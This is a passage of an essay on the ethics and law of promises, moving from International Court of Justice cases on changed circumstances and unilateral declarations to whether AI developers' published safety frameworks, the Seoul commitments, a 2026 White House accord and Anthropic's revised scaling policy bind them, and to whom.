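Iceland depended heavily on fishing, and in 1961 it settled a dispute with Britain over who could fish near its coast. Britain accepted an exclusive Icelandic zone of 12 miles. Iceland, which hoped to claim more later, agreed to give six months' notice of any extension and to let either government refer a dispute about it to the International Court of Justice. Ten years later, Iceland announced an extension, and it eventually claimed 50 nautical miles. Britain took the dispute to the Court. Iceland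 refused to appear, but wrote that the agreement had ended and that circumstances had changed.

Iceland relied partly on changes in the law. By the early 1970s, many states, including Britain, claimed twelve-mile fishing zones, so the concession for which Iceland had accepted the Court's jurisdiction no longer seemed worth much. In *Fisheries Jurisdiction Case (United Kingdom v. Iceland)* (1973), the International Court of Justice replied that the agreement was also meant to provide a way of settling later claims, and that this purpose had not changed. The Court added that Iceland had already enjoyed the benefits of the bargain. Judge Fitzmaurice compared Iceland to a man who finds, after prices have fallen, that he paid more than he needed to, which is galling but doesn't entitle him to a refund.

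Iceland also complained that modern fleets could catch far more fish, which threatened its livelihood. The judges did not decide whether this was true. The only obligation at issue was to let them hear the dispute, and better trawlers had not made that obligation more burdensome. In their words, it had "remained precisely what it was in 1961". They held by fourteen votes to one that they could hear the case.

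So a change can matter enormously to a country without transforming a particular obligation. Similarly, the neighbour's interview matters a great deal to her but does not make the dog's walk any longer. If only Article 62 applied, she would have to stay. But this doesn't settle the moral question, because Sidgwick's conscientious people also considered how much the promisor would have to sacrifice.

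#### Dams on the Danube

In 1977, Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube for electricity, flood control and navigation. Hungary stopped work in 1989 amid growing environmental concern, and announced in 1992 that it was ending the treaty. Czechoslovakia built its own version of the project and diverted much of the river. After Czechoslovakia split up, Slovakia took over its side of the dispute. In *Case concerning Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), the International Court of Justice found both states in breach and told them to carry out the treaty, taking account of what had happened since 1989.

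Hungary argued that the end of communism, the project's poorer economic prospects, and advances in environmental knowledge and law together amounted to a fundamental change. The judges thought the political system was not connected closely enough to the treaty's purpose to be an essential basis of consent. The project might have looked less profitable in 1992 than in 1977, but not by enough to transform the parties' obligations. New environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, because the treaty's general clauses on protecting water quality and nature allowed for such developments.

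Hungary also pleaded a "state of necessity", arguing that the dams threatened an ecological disaster. The judges held that it had not shown a sufficiently certain and imminent danger. They added that necessity can excuse a state for not performing a treaty but cannot end the treaty, so the state must perform again once the danger has passed. International law thus recognises something close to the distinction between an obligation that has lapsed and one that something else outweighs, though Hungary failed to establish either.

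The clauses on water and nature did not fix the environmental standards of 1977, so the judges also told the two states to take later standards into account in running the project. An open-ended duty may therefore require more of a party as knowledge grows, and may also make it harder for that party to plead that the change was unforeseen.

### Tourists on a river

Binder observes in *Change and the Law of Treaties* that treaties tend to "freeze" the law as it stood when states adopted them. A dispute over the San Juan River raised the question of scope more directly than the Danube judgment did. An 1858 treaty gave Nicaragua sovereignty over the river and Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate part of it "con objetos de comercio". By the late twentieth century, Costa Rican boats were carrying tourists, and Nicaragua objected.

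Nicaragua argued that the Spanish phrase meant "with articles of trade", so Costa Ricans could carry only goods. It also argued that even if the phrase meant "for the purposes of commerce", commerce in 1858 meant trade in goods, not services. In *Dispute regarding Navigational and Related Rights* (2009), the International Court of Justice rejected both arguments and held that the right covered paying passengers, including tourists.

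The judges said they were looking for the parties' common intention in 1858. But they reasoned that when parties use a generic word whose meaning they must know is likely to change, in a treaty meant to last indefinitely, judges should generally presume that the parties intended its meaning to develop. Because "commerce" is such a word and the right was perpetual, the judges gave the word its present meaning.

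The reasoning is consensualist in form, because it rests on what the parties presumably intended, but its effect is commitmentarian. Nicaragua had to accept a use of the river whether or not the treaty's makers had considered it, and nobody had to prove that the makers had actually intended the word's meaning to change. A consensualist can still defend the decision by arguing that when two governments grant a permanent right in general terms, they accept that the terms may come to cover new things. But this defence works only if the presumption is true of such parties, and not merely convenient for judges.

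A slightly different case would separate the two views. Suppose a letter showed that both governments had agreed in 1858 that "commerce" would never include passengers. A consensualist would treat the letter as decisive, but under Rubenfeld's method judges could discard it as a No-Application Understanding. The Court relied on a presumption about intention, so clear evidence of a contrary intention would probably have changed the result.

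Judge Skotnikov also concluded that the right covered tourists, but on more cautious grounds. He doubted that the word had an evolving meaning, but noted that Costa Rican tour boats had used the river for years without objection from Nicaragua. Under Article 31 of the *Vienna Convention*, interpreters must consider later practice that establishes the parties' agreement about what a treaty means. On his approach, Nicaragua's conduct extended the right, so the court did not need to guess what anyone had intended in 1858.

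The Court limited the right by holding that Costa Rica could not use the river for police patrols, because these are not commerce. But it allowed people living on the Costa Rican bank to travel on the river for everyday needs, such as getting to school or to a doctor. The treaty did not mention these people, but the judges thought its drafters could not have intended to cut them off from the river. This ruling relies on something closer to an ordinary tacit assumption than the ruling about tourists does.

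### Public statements by one state

All these obligations began with an agreement, but a state can also bind itself without one. In 1973, Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France refused to take part in the proceedings, but during 1974 its president and several ministers publicly announced that the tests planned for that summer would be the last in the atmosphere, and that France would then test underground.

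In the *Nuclear Tests* cases (1974), the Court held that these statements had created a legal obligation, even though Australia and New Zealand had given nothing in return and had not accepted any offer. A state may bind itself by a public declaration if it intends to be bound. The judges inferred this intention from what the French leaders had said and the circumstances in which they said it. The leaders had addressed the whole world, and other governments were entitled to rely on their words. The Court therefore thought the case no longer had any purpose and ended it without ruling on whether the tests were lawful.

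If Salice and Massin are right, the flatmate who promises to go for a run also binds herself without anyone's acceptance. But it is much less obvious that France intended a legal obligation. Judge de Castro, who dissented, thought the French government regarded its statements as political statements about national defence. The majority had good reason to consider how other governments would understand France's words. But it then called that understanding France's intention, much as Blackburn called his rule the intention of the parties.

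A case from 1986 shows that a solemn tone is not enough to make a statement binding. Mali's president had told a news agency that his government would obey a mediation commission's decision about Mali's border with Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso), even if the line ran through his own capital. The judges found that this did not bind Mali. The two states could easily have made a formal agreement binding both, so there was little reason to think that Mali meant to bind itself alone through an interview. France could not have made such an agreement with all the states affected by its tests.

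The International Law Commission drew on such cases for its *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006). A declaration binds a state if it is public, clear and specific, shows a will to be bound, and is made by someone with authority to commit the state, such as its head of government or foreign minister. It can be oral, and it can be addressed to the whole international community. To work out its legal effect, interpreters should consider its content, the circumstances and how others reacted. These principles apply to states and do not directly govern companies that publish safety frameworks.

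A state may revoke such a declaration, but not arbitrarily, so a change of mind is not enough. The Commission lists three considerations for judging whether a revocation is arbitrary: any terms in the declaration about revoking it, how far those owed the obligation have relied on it, and how far circumstances have fundamentally changed.

Courts, however, resolve doubts about what a declaration covers in favour of the state that made it. In 1995, France announced a new series of underground tests, and New Zealand asked the Court to reopen its case, arguing that its concern had always been radioactive contamination of the Pacific, whatever kind of test caused it. The Court refused because its 1974 decision rested on France's undertaking about atmospheric tests. An interpreter who looked only at the purpose of protecting the ocean might have sided with New Zealand. But France had said in 1974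 that it would move to underground tests, so even a commitmentarian would have had difficulty extending its promise to cover them.

Under international law, public declarations are thus interpreted narrowly but are hard to withdraw. This resembles the position of the consensualist neighbour who refuses to pay for the dog's operation but gives up her interview to walk it. It also makes sense for statements that nobody has bargained for, because the speaker alone chose how much to offer, but other people may have relied on the offer for years.

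### Legal and moral obligation

Courts generally would not enforce the neighbour's promise, because the owner gave her nothing in exchange and people rarely intend such favours to have legal consequences. But nobody concludes from this that she may let the dog starve, so the absence of a legal obligation is poor evidence that there is no moral one.

A court's decision to enforce a harsh contract also doesn't show that a decent creditor would insist on payment. The judge may enforce it because businesses need predictable rules, or because she can't see into people's minds. Two friends usually know far more about what they assumed than a court could find out, and they can talk to each other again. A legal excuse also settles less than a moral one. The court decided that Henry did not owe Krell the other 50 pounds, but it did not need to consider whether he owed him an apology or a friendly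 letter.

Still, judges have had to decide many disputes in which both sides had something to lose, and some of their distinctions are useful outside court. They ask whether both parties or only one relied on the circumstance that has changed, and whether the promised act has itself become different or merely less attractive to the promisor. They also ask who accepted the risk and whether the promisor caused the change.

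The cases do not show which theory of obligation is correct. Blackburn appealed to what the parties would have wanted and the Commission appealed to justice, but both arrived at a rule that excuses parties who have lost the basis on which they agreed. A consensualist and a commitmentarian could both apply such a rule without discovering that they disagree about why it is right.

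## Is a published safety framework a promise, and to whom?

Like the French government in 1974, several AI developers have publicly announced limits on what they will do, without getting anything in exchange. They set out these limits in safety frameworks, which are published policies saying which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

The central rules of a framework are usually if-then commitments. For example, a developer might worry that a future model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. It decides in advance which test results would show this, and which safeguards it would then need, such as filters on the model's answers and better protection against theft. If a model produces those results before the safeguards are ready, it delays further training or release. The developer can therefore make the commitment without knowing whether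 the danger will arise, much as the neighbour could promise to ring a vet if the dog fell ill. She could evade that promise by never looking at the dog, so a sensible framework also commits the developer to testing.

Many developers published frameworks because of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to AGORA's copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen organisations, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, committed to publishing a framework before the next summit, in France. Anthropic, another of the sixteen, already had one. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

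Each developer was to say at what point a risk would become intolerable and how it would keep its models below that threshold. If no safeguard would be enough, the organisations "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each developer sets its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate", and decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead.

### What the developers said

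Some of the Seoul text fits Klass's definition of a promise. The organisations "undertake" to develop their models responsibly and "commit" not to deploy some of them. They also agree to set out the processes "they intend to follow" when a model crosses a threshold, but that wording describes a plan rather than a promise.

The text calls all of these commitments "voluntary", which could mean that nobody forced the developers to make them or that the developers may drop them whenever they like. Every promise is voluntary in the first sense, so a commitment can be called voluntary and still be a promise.

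A developer that signed at Seoul has also made statements in two places, the joint text and its own framework. If it published a framework as it said it would, and then ignored it, it would still break the Seoul commitments, because they include a commitment to adhere to the rest. But a framework full of phrases such as "we aim to" and "we expect to" may contain little that the developer could break.

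### Who could let a developer off?

If a developer has made a promise, somebody should be able to release the developer from it. The two governments that announced the Seoul commitments are the obvious candidates, since they plainly accepted something. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2024* quotes the British Prime Minister saying that the commitments "ensure" transparency and accountability, and a Korean minister warmly welcoming them.

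But a government can welcome a commitment without being the party it was made to, just as a registrar can welcome a couple's vows. Suppose the British government told a developer that it could ignore its own thresholds. South Korea might disagree, and so might the government of the country where the developer is headquartered, which has a special role under the Seoul text. Britain's permission alone seems unlikely to release the developer from its commitment.

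Governments look more like promisees when the commitment is to give them something. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of them had not yet given the agreed access to the UK's AI Safety Institute, the government body that was to do the testing. The British government could complain about that on its own behalf, and it could also have released the three from their commitment.

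When a developer sets thresholds for biological weapons, the government is at most accepting a promise for other people's benefit. A woman might similarly promise her brother that she will pay his daughter's school fees. The daughter benefits, but the promise is to the brother, and he can ordinarily release his sister from it. If governments hold developers' promises in the same way, they can release the developers too, even though the people at risk might object.

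Employees know a company's safety framework better than most outsiders do, and an engineer might take a job there because of it. If a manager assures her at the interview that the company will follow its framework, he has probably made her a promise on the company's behalf. But she can release the company only from what it owes her, so she cannot waive a safeguard that protects strangers.

*Customers* have less claim to be the promisees of a pause commitment. They have paid for a working product and may have good reason to care whether the developer tests it, but a delay is often against their interests. If they could release the developer from the commitment, many would do so to get the new model sooner.

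Most safety thresholds are meant to protect the *public*, but most people have never heard of a safety framework, so they haven't accepted one. Salice and Massin would say that acceptance isn't necessary, but the flatmate in their example at least heard the woman promise to go for a run. The International Court of Justice treated France's statements as addressed to the whole world, but the states that relied on them had governments that could follow the news and object if France changed course.

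Release from the promise is an even greater difficulty. If every member of the public held a separate promise, a developer could never get everyone to release it. One person who refused could hold it to a threshold that everyone else had come to regard as a mistake. The developers can't have meant that, because the Seoul text says their approaches may change. An elected government might release a developer, but only on behalf of its own citizens, and a dangerous model could harm people anywhere.

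It is reasonable to say that developers promised governments some things at Seoul. It is much less clear that a framework a company posts on its website is a promise to everyone who reads it.

### Obligations with two keys

A developer might owe something to other people without having given them control over the obligation. In *Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation* (2023), the legal philosopher Crescente Molina argues that many familiar obligations are like this. Molina calls them commitments, using the word more narrowly than most people do. Either side can end a commitment in this sense, whereas only the promisee can release someone from a promise.

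In Molina's main example, Paula and John agree to be sexually faithful to each other. While the arrangement lasts, Paula owes John her fidelity, he can blame her if she has an affair, and only he can forgive her for it. But she can end her obligation by telling him that she is ending it, though not by privately changing her mind.

One could object that Paula merely gives John an overwhelming reason to release her. Molina replies that Paula takes herself to be ending the obligation, whether or not John responds reasonably. Saying that she promised fidelity only for as long as they stayed together also makes little difference, because she can end the relationship by announcing that it is over.

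Ending a commitment can still wrong somebody. Members of a political party owe it some loyalty but can resign. If one resigns mid-campaign and joins the other side, her former comrades can no longer demand her loyalty. They can resent the way she left, and Molina thinks they can demand an explanation, but not an apology, because she broke no obligation by leaving.

The Seoul text resembles this in some ways. It says that the organisations' approaches "may evolve", and that they will publicly explain any changes and their reasons. If frameworks are commitments in Molina's sense, a developer must follow its framework until it publishes a different one. It would break its commitment by secretly releasing a model without the required safeguards, but not by announcing a weaker rule and then following it. If it weakened the rule just as a model crossed the threshold, though, it might still wrong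 people in the way the departing party member does.

Molina's account leaves open who the recipient is. A commitment of this kind is still an obligation to somebody, who has to take it up, so the public's ignorance of most frameworks is as much of a problem here as it was for promises.

There is also reason to doubt that a pause commitment *should* have this form. Molina thinks the form of an obligation depends on its purpose. Fidelity is valuable partly because both partners freely continue it, so each must be able to stop. The duty not to injure people exists to protect them, and would be useless if anyone could cancel it just by saying so. A pause commitment seems much closer to the duty not to injure. People want it for the day when a developer would prefer to go ahead, so letting the developer cancel it would defeat its purpose.

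That shows a promise would have been more useful, but not that the developers made one. The dog's owner would have been better off if his neighbour had promised to pay every vet's bill, but she didn't promise that. A consensualist will therefore give the developers the second key if their frameworks reserve it for them. A commitmentarian can reply that a developer which publicly undertakes to protect people has taken on an aim that limits how it may use the key, but he must explain why that aim outweighs the express permission to make changes.

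### Can a company commit itself as a people does?

Rubenfeld's theory might remove the need to identify a promisee. He thinks a people can bind itself to principles over time without promising them to anyone else. A safety framework could be a similar founding commitment, especially for a company that says it exists to make AI safe.

Part of this applies fairly well to companies. Rubenfeld's assumption of a single lasting subject is less of a problem for them, because the law already treats a company as one person however often its directors and shareholders change, and the company still owes its debts when a new chief executive takes over. A company may also need to hold itself to an old decision when a rival releases a better model.

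However, his defence of constitutional commitments depends on the value of democratic self-government, and a company has no comparable claim to govern itself. Living up to its framework matters because it keeps the company from hurting people. Most of the people it might hurt are outsiders, who have little reason to care whether it is being true to itself.

Rubenfeld also relies on a separation between the judges who interpret the Constitution and the people who can amend it. In a company, the executives who want to release a model may also interpret the framework and have the power to rewrite it. They could use paradigm cases to interpret it, but no independent court would make them do so.

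Powell's argument from oaths may be more useful here. The Seoul text requires developers to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" for keeping their commitments. An employee who agrees to assess whether models are safe enough to release accepts a duty of her own to assess them honestly. Like a judge, she accepts it without knowing which cases will come before her, and she has that duty even if nobody can say exactly to whom the company owes its framework.

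### What use is a commitment its maker can amend?

Whichever classification is right, a developer can ordinarily amend its own framework. Sceptics conclude that a framework binds nobody, and they can borrow Hobbes's argument that someone bound only to himself is not bound at all. Molina quotes another line from Hobbes, "where Liberty ceaseth, there beginneth Obligation", and a similar remark by the twentieth-century philosopher Bernard Williams that once someone is under an obligation, "there is no escaping it". Sceptics would say that a developer that can escape by editing a document had no obligation in the first place, and that in practice it would follow its framework while that was easy and amend it as soon as that became hard.

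Molina answers that we have to look at what obligations do for people instead of defining "obligation" so that nobody can release herself from one. Paula's fidelity affects what she may do tonight and what John can reproach her for, even though she could end it tomorrow. If someone still refuses to call this an obligation, Molina thinks the remaining disagreement is probably about the word.

A developer can argue that an amendable framework binds until somebody amends it. Parliament can repeal a tax, but until it does, its members have to pay. Similarly, if a team releases a model on Tuesday without the required safeguards, it breaks the framework even though the board could have changed the rule on Monday. This matters most when the people who release models are not the people who can amend the framework. The team then has to ask for a change, the board has to consider it, and somebody may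 leak the request. If one executive can do both, he has to do little more than announce the amendment before releasing the model.

Even a framework that its developer can amend may bind the developer in how it makes changes. A developer that signed the Seoul commitments owes the public an explanation of any change. It might try to remove that duty by amendment, but the text of the commitments makes this difficult. The approaches that may evolve are those in the numbered paragraphs, and the duty to explain changes comes before them. The developers also describe these approaches as ways of achieving certain outcomes, such as managing risks effectively. A developer that gave up managing risks would be abandoning the commitments and could hardly claim to have updated its approach.

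The undertaking not to deploy a model whose risks are intolerable is in one of the numbered paragraphs, so a developer could argue that it may change that undertaking too, provided it explains why. But the text allows changes because of "the evolving state of the science". That reason plainly covers replacing a bad test with a better one, and less obviously covers lowering standards because customers are impatient. A consensualist would ask whether the signatories understood the clause to allow changes for commercial reasons, and a commitmentarian would say that using it this way defeats the purpose of the document. Both could accept that a clause permitting revision need not permit it for every reason.

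The remaining reply is that other people's reliance can create obligations even if the framework was not a promise. Suppose an engineer turns down a better-paid job because a developer's framework says it will delay dangerous models. The framework also says it may change, so she can't reasonably expect it to stay the same for her whole career. But she can expect the company to follow it in the meantime and to tell her if it stops doing so. If the directors had already decided to drop the rule and let her sign her contract without telling her, they wronged her. Their duty to tell her is close to the duty to warn in Scanlon's weaker principles.

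The public is in a different position. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six ways of governing AI. He treats developers' voluntary commitments as the mechanism that actually governs the most capable systems, but considers them the weakest institutional design of the six. If he is right, almost everyone depends on these commitments, but that isn't the same as relying on them. Someone who walks under a crane depends on its cable without having thought about it. The crane's owner has a duty to maintain the cable anyway, because its failure could kill people. Similarly, a developer's duty not to endanger the public does not come from its framework and doesn't disappear when the framework changes.

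Reliance by governments may matter more than reliance by employees. Legislators may decide not to regulate because developers have frameworks. If a developer then weakens its framework and announces the change on the day of a release, legislators have no time to pass a law. An engineer at the company can at least resign when she hears the news, but ordinary people can't move out of a dangerous model's reach. Reliance therefore supports a duty to give early warning, and perhaps to keep the old safeguards until others have had time to respond. It doesn't support a duty never to revise a framework, since nobody could reasonably have relied on a framework never changing.

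### A "morally binding" accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes it as a one-page, legally unenforceable agreement and says other executives at the meeting, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, did not sign. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to "a constitution".

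Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes much of the accord's text. Each company commits to monitoring its models, having an internal team check that the monitoring works, bringing in an independent auditor or evaluator, and having an independent committee of its board oversee all this. These measures commit companies to checking models and fixing problems, but unlike the Seoul text, they include no threshold at which a company must hold a model back. The accord also does not name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

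The companies' own words matter more than Trump's, because he can't put them under a moral obligation by saying that they have one. The accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law later, but that, regardless, "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The most natural meaning of "morally binding" is therefore that the companies have given their word and would do wrong to break it, although no court will make them keep it. The neighbour is in the same position when she promises to look after the dog.

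It remains unclear to whom the companies made their promise. The accord's subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". If the companies made a joint commitment in Gilbert's sense, none of them could withdraw alone, and Google could rebuke Meta for failing to hire an auditor. But the phrase "each of our companies" suggests six separate undertakings. And if the companies owe the audits only to each other, they could all agree to drop them, and might do so if they found the audits expensive.

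In the text, the public and the companies' customers are also people who should be able to have confidence in the technology. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta similarly says in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) that the companies want to give "the American people and our customers confidence" that the technology works as intended. On an expectation theory, a company that deliberately invites people's confidence has some responsibility not to betray it. The company owes this only to people who hear of the accord and care about the assurance, and it is unclear what would count as a betrayal. A company could, for example, keep monitoring its models in some form and claim that its controls were still "robust".

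The comparison with a constitution makes the accord sound more permanent than it is. A constitution is law, and courts can enforce it against the people in power. Zuckerberg also called the accord "a start", and Basu reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic stressed the same thing to reporters. These remarks suggest that the companies expected the accord's terms to change, but they don't imply that the companies may ignore what they have already signed.

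The terms soon became more specific. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that a White House task force on AI adopted its charter on 15 October and had 120 days to consider how the government should handle the technology. Members of the task force met the companies on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed there to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The White House said more cautiously that each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the end of January, which is closer to a plan than a promise. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news outlet Semafor, which still called the accord "nonbinding",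 presumably in the legal sense.

The dates make some failures easier to recognise. People can argue for months about whether a company's controls are robust, but there is less room to argue about whether it has an external auditor on 1 January. The December meeting also makes the government look more like a promisee, since its officials discussed with the companies what they should do and by when. If the government is a promisee, the White House could presumably give a company more time. But if customers and the public had also accepted a promise, the company might still owe them the audit by the original date.

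## Did Anthropic break a commitment when it dropped its pledge to pause?

From September 2023, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, included a commitment to pause the training or release of more powerful models if the company's safeguards fell behind. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that left this commitment out. The old wording plainly covered a developer with a dangerous model and inadequate safeguards, so the dispute is about whether the commitment persisted. Anthropic says it no longer made sense, and critics say the company went back on its word.

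### What the policy said before 2026

Anthropic's original policy set out "AI Safety Levels", each of which listed the safeguards a model would need once it reached certain capabilities (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, for the research organisation GovAI). Anthropic wrote early on that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company can't keep up with its own safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reproduces a passage from the policy that puts this more directly: "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

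The last version before the change, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), used similar language. It opens by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic also treated small details of the policy as requirements. In October 2024, it published a list of the ways it had fallen short in the first year, which included finishing a set of tests three days late.

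But the policy's text always allowed Anthropic to revise it, as Oliver Habryka, one of the sharpest critics of the change, agrees. The policy also contained an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through the versions. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The exception in the second version, from October 2024, was much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

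A careful reader in 2025 would therefore have found a commitment to pause, an exception in case rivals were reckless, and a power to rewrite both. In 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy rather than invoking the exception.

### What the new version took out and put in

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Some demanding safeguards moved from the company's own plans to its recommendations for the industry. For example, Anthropic had expected to need security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model. It now recommends this security to the industry, and says of such recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

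Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard it already had. It still promises to maintain existing protections, such as its filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The change affects safeguards that more capable models would need later. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from a high standard and could lower it if competitors did not adopt something similar, whereas it now starts from a lower standard and will raise it if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

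To compensate, the new policy requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous its models are and why it thinks their benefits justify the risk. Anthropic may go ahead partly on the grounds that rivals' models would make the world dangerous anyway. If that argument plays a major role in a decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

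Anthropic must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, which the policy describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". One goal was to develop an internal method for finding ways around its weapons filters that worked at least as well as paying outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company had only "moderate confidence" of finishing by January 2027 but finished in October 2026. This is one success, and Anthropic judged it itself, but the goal was specific and had a deadline.

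Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 without restoring the general pause commitment. Anthropic says Version 3.1 makes it clearer that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) does contain a narrower commitment to delay. It applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could replace all its researchers and engineers or dramatically speed up AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to building one. Anthropic would lose least by pausing in that situation. It must then hold back until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

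### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. According to PC Gamer, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

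Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, has defended it at greater length in his own name. In 2023, he worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to develop the idea of such policies. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, after it made the original commitment.

He says the policy was always open to revision, and that it specifically warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that people could easily have got a different impression, and that Anthropic is responsible for that.

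Karnofsky also thinks that a lone pause could leave the world less safe. A developer may be unable to show that its model is safe or to convince anyone that it is dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer argue confidently that one of its models posed little risk of helping amateurs to make weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects this kind of uncertainty to last a long time. He thinks a company that paused during it would look deluded, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire staff.

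Karnofsky had hoped that policies like Anthropic's would lead to regulation strict enough to bind everyone, but they didn't. He says he had known this for some time, and that the main reason for the rewrite was that the old policy was badly designed. Its higher levels seemed to require protection against the best-resourced states. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well need such protection within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to build it in time without a pause that might last for years. Staff who assessed the models therefore felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models were still below the thresholds. He doesn't think their conclusions were unreasonable, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

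If Karnofsky is right about the design, the commitment was a mistake from the beginning. That is a good reason to use a power of amendment, but it isn't a change of circumstances. As Sidgwick observed, few people think a foolish promise isn't binding.

His point about regulation is closer to a claim that circumstances changed, but people dispute how much the lack of regulation excuses. One commenter replied to him that under Europe's code of practice for AI, companies are already supposed to go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable. Williams and Freund think Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if nothing else can solve the problem. Another commenter, I.M.J. McInnis, accused the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of making a pause harder to discuss by dismissing the idea in his essays. If so, Anthropic helped create the circumstances it now complains of, as the neighbour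 did when she chose day three for her interview. Its defenders point to its published risk assessments and its work with outside evaluators. They may be right that it has done more than its rivals, but when a company says it has to change its plans because governments won't act, people can reasonably ask what it urged those governments to do.

### What the critics say

Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", as Ulysses had his sailors tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Mowshowitz also reproduces an exchange in which someone complained that the policy did not say when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, replied that "the conditions under which Anthropic commits to pausing in the RSP are very clear" and accused the complainer of not having read the policy.

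Hubinger has since said that he was explaining where the policy drew its lines, and did not mean that Anthropic would never move them. His words can be read that way, and he was apparently sincere, because he had predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force a pause. But someone who had just received that answer would have been unlikely to conclude that the board could delete the lines.

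Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, is the most useful witness because he thinks the new policy is better and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the charge. He considers the Hubinger exchange a poor example that critics have taken out of context. But he says that much of the policy's first version, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, "presented a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than the company now takes. He thinks this showed poor judgement and includes himself among those who acted badly.

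The critics also say that people relied on the commitment. A commenter who writes as aysja said Anthropic had broken a meaningful promise on which people had based career decisions. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh accused Anthropic of using its commitments to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary measures when governments were considering stricter laws. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment, but replied that the early commitments were meant to make laws more likely, by showing that such rules could work inside a company.

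Karnofsky replied to aysja that there was probably some truth in such claims, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what and who had made important plans because of it. Mostly, he had seen people repeat the Hubinger quotation. It is fair to ask for specifics, and the critics have only partly provided them. Habryka's testimony and Thomas's admission are good evidence of what employees said, but there is much less evidence that anyone relied on it. Ruben Bloom reports that employees justified their work to him at first by saying that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI forward, and later by pointing to the scaling policy. This shows that the policy reassured people, or was supposed to, but not that a particular person gave something up because of it. However, people may have reasons for not discussing their job offers in public.

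Some critics never believed Anthropic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, says he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had the slightest confidence in the policy. On an expectation theory of promising, he has no complaint on his own behalf.

Finally, critics say a pledge that a company can drop at will is not a real pledge. After the change, Habryka objected to Anthropic's employees describing the new policy's contents as commitments, and Mowshowitz thinks the right word is "intending". Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could not drop the old policy at will. He began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, and it took a year of hard work. He also credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with weapons, because it made everyone in the company aware that this was a public goal. But the critics wanted a commitment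 that would hold even when the company's leaders no longer agreed with it, and this one only delayed the change by a year.

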